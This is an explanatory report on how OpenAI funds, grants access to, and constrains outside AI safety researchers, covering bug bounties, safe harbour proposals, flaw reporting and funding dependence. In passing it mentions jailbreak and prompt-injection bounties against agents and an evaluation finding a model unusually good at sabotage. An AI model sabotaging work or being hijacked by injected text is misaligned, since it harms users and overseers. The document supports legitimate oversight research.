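OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios that the company wanted more of this work (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). In October 2026, OpenAI joined Nvidia, Anthropic, Google and others in providing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission Consortium, a research hub (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026).

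None of this should count as funding for AI safety research, because the scientists are using the models, not studying their risks.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company's biodefence programme gives trusted partners access to a biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, for work such as developing countermeasures. The document also lists Los Alamos among OpenAI's past biosecurity partners. The programme is harder to classify because, like Daybreak in cybersecurity, it may prevent harm without revealing much about the dangers of the model itself.

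## What can researchers do without a contract?

Researchers who have no agreement with OpenAI can test the models it sells, study the internals of the ones it has released for download, and earn bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults). They can often publish without asking OpenAI first, which METR and Apollo cannot do when they test a model before its release. But researchers without an agreement mostly see what any customer sees, and OpenAI can suspend their accounts.

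| Route | Who can use it | Money | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | Customers in supported countries | The researcher pays | No general requirement |
| Researcher Access Program | Academics, other research organisations and non-profits that do research | Up to $1,000 in API credits | No general requirement |
| Security Bug Bounty | The public | Up to $100,000 | Until OpenAI authorises release |
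| Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Reportedly up to $7,500 | Not specified in the launch announcement |
| Bio Bounty Program | Approved applicants | Up to $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Open-weight models | Anyone | None | None |

### Paid access and free credits

In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API, including work on safety problems and bias. It asks researchers to report safety and security issues immediately, but does not ask them to submit their papers for approval. When a paper concerns security or misuse, OpenAI may take "appropriate actions to protect our users", which could mean fixing the fault or closing an account.

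The Researcher Access Program helps people who can't afford to pay. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little money or institutional support, but they need a current affiliation, so a researcher working alone does not qualify. OpenAI checks that the applicant is genuine and that the proposal fits its research priorities.

OpenAI reviews applications for credits every three months, and the credits take another four to six weeks to arrive. Someone who just misses the March review could wait more than four months. The credits expire after a year, and researchers who change universities can't transfer them.

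What $1,000 can pay for depends on the study. If each answer costs one cent, it pays for 100,000 answers, plenty to survey how a model responds to simple questions. If an agent uses $20 of computing on each long task, it pays for only 50 attempts, too few to measure a rare failure. METR's use of OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack would have cost 400 times the maximum grant.

OpenAI also offers ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, but that programme provides access, training and support for scientific work in general, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

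### What outsiders can and can't learn

API access is well suited to comparing models' answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) stud
ied how people and models choose between two answers when principles conflict. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is tired and can't concentrate. One answer might list every illness that fits, and another might reassure him. Someone who values accuracy most may prefer a different answer from someone who wants to reduce his anxiety.

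The researchers worked out which principles people had favoured in two public datasets, compared the results with the preferences of GPT‑4o and two competing models, and found significant differences. But outsiders can't trace GPT‑4o's preferences to their source without access to its training data and internal workings. The people who rated its answers may have had unusual priorities, or their priorities may have been ordinary and the training failed to reproduce them.

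Researchers can also use language models to read more than any team of people could. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, used them to classify 1.4 million citations in about half a million scientific papers by whether the scientists had used an AI model or only mentioned it. They corrected for the classifier's mistakes, which would otherwise have led them to overstate adoption by 22 per cent.

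Their method misses any use that a paper doesn't cite. OpenAI's records could fill part of that gap by showing how often scientists ask ChatGPT to write code or plan an experiment, but outsiders don't have those records.

Researchers without a contract usually can't use unreleased models either. OpenAI made an exception in December 2024, when it let safety researchers apply to try o3‑mini and other forthcoming models. The *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited participants to safety research and allowed the company to review their prompts and withdraw access without notice. The terms also prohibited using the models' answers to train another model. This ruled out using the new models as teachers in weak-to-strong experiments, the first topic on OpenAI's list for the Fast Grants.

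### Open-weight models and a public contest

Researchers have the most freedom with gpt-oss, because they can run it on their own computers. They can record its internal activity, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, and OpenAI cannot cut off their access by suspending an account. Trišović and colleagues estimate that 78 per cent of the models scientists have adopted since 2019 were open-weight, and these advantages help explain why. Scientists also customised open models in 40 per cent of adoptions, compared with 18 per cent for closed models.

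gpt-oss and the model behind ChatGPT are different, so a researcher who finds a flaw in one has to test the other separately. Researchers also can't use gpt-oss to study the filters and monitoring that OpenAI puts around its commercial models.

In August 2025 OpenAI held a public contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, to red-team the smaller version of gpt-oss. It offered $500,000 in prizes. A contest can attract people who would never apply for a grant, but the organiser still chooses the model and decides which flaws deserve a prize.

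### Bug bounties

OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 security vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, but most rewards are far smaller. DIGIT reported an average reward of $590.95 over three months in early 2026.

OpenAI's rules for this bounty exclude most of what a safety researcher would study, including jailbreaks, harmful answers and false statements. OpenAI argues that such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. This argument is reasonable for a model's general tendency to make things up, but weaker for a specific failure that OpenAI could block with a filter. OpenAI accepts unpaid reports of these problems through a separate form, and may occasionally reward academic work on model safety.

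The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March, fills part of this gap. It pays researchers for finding ways to make an agent harm its user or leak private data, for example, even if no ordinary security flaw is involved. An attack that uses text to hijack the agent must work at least half the time to qualify. One that works 30 per cent of the time would not qualify, though someone who tried it on 1,000 users could expect to succeed with 300.

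The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope, but OpenAI will consider other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

OpenAI runs private campaigns to find jailbreaks on dangerous biology. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten test questions. In July 2026, OpenAI made the biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can earn more than public bounties usually pay, but they have much less freedom to tell anyone what they found.

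### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

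The promises would cover research into anything a model does wrong, including answers that a company's usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would protect other people's data, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details secret for 90 days. A company could not reserve the right to decide for itself who had acted in good faith.

Participants in the toxicologist's study of chatbots and poisons will type questions that look like preparations for murder. If OpenAI suspends her account halfway through, she loses the study and any other work that depends on the account. She might avoid that risk by choosing a different subject from the start, and nobody else would know what she had decided not to test.

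Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They also wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their evidence came from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it can't show how many others gave up.

Researchers also had some reason to fear legal action. When OpenAI tried to get a lawsuit by *The New York Times* dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. That was a commercial dispute over copyright, but the allegation might still alarm a university's lawyers.

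### How much OpenAI has adopted

OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues named OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, as partial exceptions to the industry's usual practice. OpenAI has not adopted the promise about accounts.

| The 2024 proposal | OpenAI's published terms |
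|---|---|
| No lawsuits over good-faith research into any flaw | Safe harbour for security and "model issues research" that follows its rules |
| No suspensions for good-faith research | No such promise, but researchers can appeal |
| Independent review of applications for access | OpenAI reviews them itself |
| Details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days | Details secret until OpenAI authorises release, with a target of 90 days |

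Under the proposal, a researcher can publish when the agreed period ends, but OpenAI's bounty rules require her to keep waiting if the company misses its target.

It is also unclear how far the legal protection goes. OpenAI tells recipients of research credits that its Usage Policies still apply to them. The bounty rules override other agreements where they conflict, and they protect research into model issues. But they also limit researchers to testing what is in scope, which excludes the content of a model's answers. The toxicologist could reasonably read these rules as protecting her study, though a cautious lawyer could have good reason to advise her not to rely on them. OpenAI could settle this by stating which tests of a model's refusals it permits.

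### Reporting a flaw once

Researchers also need to know what to do after they find a flaw. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed that developers accept standard reports of every kind of flaw, protect the people who send them, and help the reports reach everyone affected. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues turned much of this proposal into a working system.

They first compared 12 existing ways to report flaws, two of them run by OpenAI. OpenAI's security form has four required fields, while its form for harmful content has six to nine. Neither allows anonymous reports, which might discourage someone who fears losing her account. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's channels.

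Suppose a researcher finds a fault that affects models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At present she has to find three forms and describe the fault on each. If she tells only OpenAI, the others may never hear of it, since there is little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors. With FLARE-AI, she would fill in one form, which requires as few as six answers, and choose who receives it. The system produces a standard report that other organisations' software can read. It does not store the report unless she decides to send it.

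Two people from OpenAI were among the 49 experts who advised on the design of FLARE-AI. Several of the organisations involved have promised to connect their own systems to it, but OpenAI does not seem to have announced that it will replace its separate forms or adopt the wider 2025 proposal. FLARE-AI would make reports easier to send, but it can't make a developer fix anything, and the researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

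### The case for limits

OpenAI controls access mainly to prevent misuse. In comments to the US government on open-weight models, OpenAI said it released GPT‑2 in stages and published the full model only after seeing no significant misuse. It offered the more capable GPT‑3 through an API, which brought in money and made misuse easier to detect and stop. A safe harbour could weaken that control if every attacker who got caught claimed to be a researcher.

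Longpre and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their safe harbour would protect only people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules, and it would not cover crimes. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a company has time to investigate before it sues. It is less convincing for suspensions, because OpenAI may have to stop a real attacker within minutes. When OpenAI tested its monitoring of ChatGPT agent, its staff banned every active outside tester, so a stranger doing similar research has little reason to expect better treatment.

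Privacy is another good reason for limits. OpenAI's bounty rules tell researchers to use only their own accounts and, if they come across someone else's data, to stop, report it and delete their copies. People also tell ChatGPT things they would not want a university to read, which justifies keeping the raw conversations closed but not withholding all usage data. Meta, for example, has given researchers access to data about its users through the University of Michigan.

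The 2024 proposal suggests a similar arrangement for testing AI models. A university or non-profit would approve researchers in advance and give them access it could trace, so that OpenAI could recognise their work in its monitoring. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. OpenAI already checks the organisations that use its stronger cybersecurity models, so it has experience of vetting people for sensitive work. Under the proposal, though, a university could approve a study that OpenAI would prefer not to see, provided that OpenAI didn't choose only universities friendly to it.

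## How large is this support, and does it make researchers dependent?

OpenAI has announced about $24.5 million for outside safety research since 2023, part of which came from Eric Schmidt. That is a tiny sum for OpenAI, and other funders give comparable amounts to the same field. Many academics could probably replace the money, but they would find it much harder to replace access to OpenAI's unreleased models, which only the company can give.

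### Counting the research money

| Programme | Amount counted | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs to AI | $1 million | None |
| Cybersecurity grants of 2023 | $1 million | How much was cash and how much API credits |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | Schmidt's share |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Whether OpenAI gave more than its charity's 2024 payment |
| AI and mental health | $2 million | A maximum, and OpenAI has not named the winners |
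| Alignment Project | $7.5 million | How much OpenAI has paid so far |
| Research network on AI and children | $2 million | A new pledge |
| Total | $24.5 million | |

For the two shared funds, the table counts only OpenAI's contribution. Counting both funds in full would give about $62 million, most of it from other contributors. Adding the $950,000 for Berkeley that Observer lists among the charity's 2024 grants would count that money twice, because it was part of the Fast Grants.

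A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the Fast Grants money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. The commenter gave no source, but the claim fits the accounts of OpenAI's charity. If it is right, OpenAI's own money comes to at most $19.5 million.

Outsiders can confirm only about a quarter of the total, using the charity's 2024 tax return. OpenAI may well have paid much of the rest through its commercial company. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned WTOP News that such forms are a poor guide to how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission.

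The table leaves out the 2026 cybersecurity credits, which total $1.01 billion, about 40 times the research money. But the credits are mainly for using OpenAI's models, and they cost OpenAI less than their face value. If OpenAI spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar it charges, a $1,000 credit costs it $400.

OpenAI has not published enough information to calculate its total spending on outside safety work. It has not disclosed what it pays red teamers or testing organisations, or how many researchers have received API credits. It announced the size of each Safety Fellowship award but no total. Twenty fellows at the maximum of about $150,000 each would cost about $3 million.

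The $24.5 million covers three and a half years, so it averages $7 million a year, well under 1 per cent of OpenAI's annual revenue. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it valued the Foundation's 26 per cent stake at about $130 billion, which made the whole company worth about $500 billion. OpenAI has announced about one dollar for outside safety research for every $20,000 of that value.

The Foundation has far more to give, but it started with health. Zaremba wrote that in April 2026 it announced its first $100 million of grants for life sciences and curing diseases, about four times the table's total. If even a fifth of its planned AI resilience grants went to model safety, that would also exceed the table's total.

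### Other funders

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI models. That figure covers a single call for proposals, so the organisation's total giving to AI safety is larger. In February 2025 Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, announced another $10 million for 27 projects on the basic science of AI safety (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). That averages about $370,000 a project, nearly twice the average Fast Grant.

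Donors are also giving more to organisations that test models. METR received commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly three times what OpenAI announced for outside research in three and a half years.

Open Philanthropy's call covered several of the same subjects as the Fast Grants, including interpretability and better use of human feedback. It funded researchers at seven of the 13 American institutions that received Fast Grants from OpenAI's charity: Berkeley, Stanford, Princeton, Michigan, Cornell, Texas and the Toyota Technological Institute. The two funders may have supported different people there, but alignment researchers at these institutions had somewhere else to apply. That makes them less dependent on OpenAI, and makes it more likely that some of their work would have gone ahead without its money.

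OpenAI's closest competitors offer similar help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies, compares their support for outside safety research.

| Company | Mentors | Money | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A four-month fellowship, and MATS | Usually $1,000 in API credits | "A very limited number" of testing partnerships |
| OpenAI | MATS | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, and up to $1,000 in API credits | Trusted outside assessors |
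| Google DeepMind | MATS | A fund of $5 million to $15 million a year | Possible for recipients of the fund |

The Google DeepMind figure is doubtful, because the institute took it from another organisation's directory of grants. If it is correct, Google DeepMind gives roughly one to two times as much each year as OpenAI. Anthropic's main contribution is probably its fellowship, which also pays researchers, but the institute gives no total for it. The institute found no mentoring or grants for outside safety researchers at Meta, xAI or any of the other four companies.

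### How money shapes research without censorship

A funder influences research as soon as it announces a subject. OpenAI turned down nearly all of the 2,700 proposals that researchers wrote for the Fast Grants. Some of the rejected applicants had spent weeks thinking about superhuman AI because there was money for it, and a few probably kept working on it. A researcher with one idea about weak-to-strong training and another about whether AI companies keep their promises would naturally have developed the first.

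In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) argue that the technology industry's incentives can affect which questions seem worth asking and which answers lead to grants, awards and permanent jobs. This influence is their main worry. They fear that AI research could repeat the pattern of drug research, where companies may neglect diseases of the poor.

OpenAI's latest pledge shows how narrow the choice can be. The $2 million for research on children is meant to fund tools that measure the risks and opportunities of AI, partly to "inform safer products", according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Researchers need good measurements, and a good tool can detect harm as easily as benefit. But a company with young users also needs better measurement for its own purposes.

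The hope of another grant can affect when researchers publish as well as what they study. Imagine a doctoral student who has two results ready a month before OpenAI reviews her funding. One shows that a training method works, and the other shows that an OpenAI model ignores its safety rules when a user writes in Welsh. She publishes the first immediately but checks the second again. Both papers may be accurate, but if many students do the same, the public will hear good news sooner than bad.

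Dependence on access can have a stronger effect than dependence on money. A laboratory that loses a grant can apply to another funder, but only OpenAI can give testers early access to its models. This gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even when they refuse its money.

Researchers may also depend on AI companies for future jobs. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Samuel Bowman was at New York University when Open Philanthropy funded his work on human feedback. He later joined Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute counts one of his proposals among the company's plans for alignment. Philanthropic funding did not keep him out of industry, and there is no reason it should have. Alignment researchers can do useful work inside a company, but the public loses an outside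 critic each time one is hired.

People also move between companies and funders. Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, now heads the Foundation's work on AI for civil society and philanthropy, according to Observer. She knows the company well, but a charity that wants to criticise OpenAI may hesitate to apply for funding.

### What studies of AI funding have found

Gnewuch and Ruas examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. These are better evidence of who paid than the authors' employers, but they miss any funding that authors leave out.

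Companies funded 0.6 per cent of the papers in 1998, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Over the last five years of the study, companies funded about 10 per cent of papers, while public bodies and non-profits funded 51 per cent. The other 39 per cent named no funder. Direct company grants therefore support a minority of academic AI research, although companies influence more of it by employing researchers and providing computing power.

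About 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. This may partly be because companies choose researchers who are already successful. Company-funded papers also cited one another more than expected, but only by about 2 per cent, and they cited more recent work.

None of these measurements shows that company money changed a finding. A paper can cite other industry papers and still be right, and the data end before OpenAI's grant programmes began. The method might also misclassify some of OpenAI's grants, because Gnewuch and Ruas counted a funder as industry only if it was neither public nor non-profit, and a charity paid many of the Fast Grants.

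An earlier study that they cite, which is closer to the subject of safety, found that 59 per cent of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. That is a lot, but a tie can be anything from a full-time job to a small grant years earlier, so having one is weak evidence that a paper is biased.

### What drug trials show

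Medicine has much better evidence. Researchers have compared company-funded trials with others since the 1990s. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that they can do this because most trials declare who paid for them and many trials in the same area are similar enough to combine.

Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that had made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

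| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| The conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. If 50 of the independent studies drew favourable conclusions, about 67 of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate quality for the results and low quality for the conclusions. On harmful side effects, its reviewers had only four papers and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

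The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that these checks cannot detect whatever causes the difference. One possible cause is the choice of comparison. For example, a company could make its new painkiller look better by testing it against a weak dose of an old one, even if the trial was otherwise well run.

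AI evaluations leave at least as much room for such choices. A developer can ask testers about cybersecurity but not persuasion, or give them a week when they need a month, without making any number in their report wrong. The finding about conclusions is also a reason for readers to judge the results for themselves when a report calls a risk "low".

The size of the effect in drug research doesn't carry over to AI. A drug company usually wants to hear that its product works. An AI developer would like tests to find very little dangerous ability but a great deal of scientific ability, and in biology these can be the same ability. A study of interpretability methods also doesn't test a product, so it is hard to say what result would favour OpenAI.

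The medical evidence is therefore most relevant to tests of OpenAI's own models, and least relevant to the basic research that the Alignment Project and many of the Fast Grants support. Red Queen Bio's experiment with GPT‑5 most resembles a sponsored drug trial, because OpenAI made the model and had also invested in the laboratory that tested it.

### What is known about OpenAI's recipients

The best-known cases give mixed evidence of dependence. The Berkeley researchers named OpenAI among the funders of their StruQ defence, then published StruQ's weaknesses and a better method. This was good scientific practice, but it took little courage because the flaws were in their own work, not in an OpenAI product.

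Apollo Research has more money at stake. OpenAI offers to pay for its assessments and is one of the companies behind the AI Safety Fund, which gave Apollo a grant. These ties have not stopped Apollo from publishing unwelcome findings, such as that GPT‑5.3‑Codex was unusually good at sabotage, but readers can't tell from its reports whether it would have been harsher without these ties.

METR refuses payment, which few organisations could afford to do without large donors. Donations could also cover the use of models that METR gets free from OpenAI, but they could not have bought its staff access to OpenAI's offices.

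Withheld findings are the hardest to study, because confidentiality agreements cover much of the testing and researchers who drop a subject to please a funder rarely say so. A lack of public complaints would therefore be very weak evidence that recipients are independent.

OpenAI could make a fair test possible by releasing, with the applicants' permission, the names of the 50 Fast Grants winners and the 50 applicants who came closest to winning. The two groups should be similar, since a slightly different panel might have chosen some of the unsuccessful applicants instead. Researchers could count how many in each group had published criticism of OpenAI's models and how many had gone to work there. If 15 of the unsuccessful applicants but only 5 of the winners had criticised OpenAI, that would be a serious warning. The Safety Fellowship will offer a simpler check on recruitment after February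 2027, if OpenAI names the fellows.

### Would researchers be better off without it?

The best argument for OpenAI's support is that outside researchers need more funding than they have. Schmidt Sciences calls AI safety science "an essential yet underfunded area", and the low success rates for OpenAI's grants suggest the same. A student who cannot get a fellowship is independent of OpenAI but may not do any safety research.

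This argument is only moderately strong for money, because OpenAI is one funder among several. Its strength also depends a good deal on the recipient. A professor with nine funders could lose OpenAI's grant and keep most of her team, but a student on a Fast Grants fellowship relied on OpenAI for his whole stipend. The grants were also most likely to make a difference to students, so the people they helped most may also have been the most dependent on OpenAI.

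The Alignment Project can offer its researchers computing power and expert advice as well as money, so they do not have to get these from OpenAI. But if they need to study a model as powerful as OpenAI's best, only a few companies can help.

The argument is strongest for early access. Without OpenAI's cooperation, outsiders could not have tested GPT‑5.6 Sol without its guardrails, and the public would know less about the risks. A tester who refused such access would protect their independence but would have much less to report. It makes more sense to accept the access and try to get better terms.

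OpenAI has made a good case for giving money with few conditions. When it announced its gift to the Alignment Project, it said the field needs "uncorrelated" work. If ten teams share an assumption that turns out to be wrong, all ten fail, so it is worth funding some people who start from a different assumption. A company is badly placed to choose those people because it will tend to prefer ideas like its own.

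Pooled funds help with this, and they also make the loss of one donor less damaging. OpenAI supplies about 21 per cent of the Alignment Project's money. If it had withdrawn before the awards, the fund could still have paid for about 48 of the 60 projects. The Fast Grants, by contrast, could hardly have existed without OpenAI.

Evidence from medicine gives some support for pooling funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. Companies may share the cost of trials that are more likely to fail, which would also explain the gap. Even with other funders, 80 per cent is still high, so adding a second funder evidently doesn't make a trial neutral.

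It also matters who else is behind a pooled fund. Governments and charities back the Alignment Project alongside technology companies, but an association of AI developers runs the AI Safety Fund. A fund run by developers protects a researcher from OpenAI's displeasure, but not from any preference that all the companies share, such as avoiding research that would support stricter laws.

### How an outside scorecard rates OpenAI

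The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, included "Supporting External Safety Research" among the 37 indicators in its July 2026 index. The criteria are mentoring, funding and access beyond the public API, such as access to unreleased models or models without safeguards, or permission to retrain the most advanced models. These criteria are sensible, but they don't cover whether researchers may choose their own questions or publish without approval.

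OpenAI has no separate grade for this indicator because seven outside experts graded whole subject areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each could weight the indicators as they liked. Support for outside research falls under "Existential Safety", along with the company's strategy for extreme risks, its internal monitoring and its own safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ in this area, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

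The D+ is a poor measure of OpenAI's grants because the grading scale for the area describes strategies and safeguards and does not mention outside researchers. The evidence the institute gave the experts for this indicator also omitted the Fast Grants, the AI Safety Fund and the Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI had announced two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

OpenAI did better on outside testing. It ranked first in risk assessment, with a C+, partly because the Future of Life Institute considered its work with external testers diverse. The experts gave their grades before the Hugging Face attack and the embedded assessments. OpenAI's overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4, fell from 2.31 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C.

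The institute has strong views. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute chose the indicators and collected the evidence, although the experts decided the grades. In 2026 it also began asking companies about their financial ties to each outside evaluator, any role they have in its governance, and how much it depends on them for business. OpenAI was one of five companies that returned the survey. Regular answers to those questions would make dependence much easier to judge than a single letter grade does.
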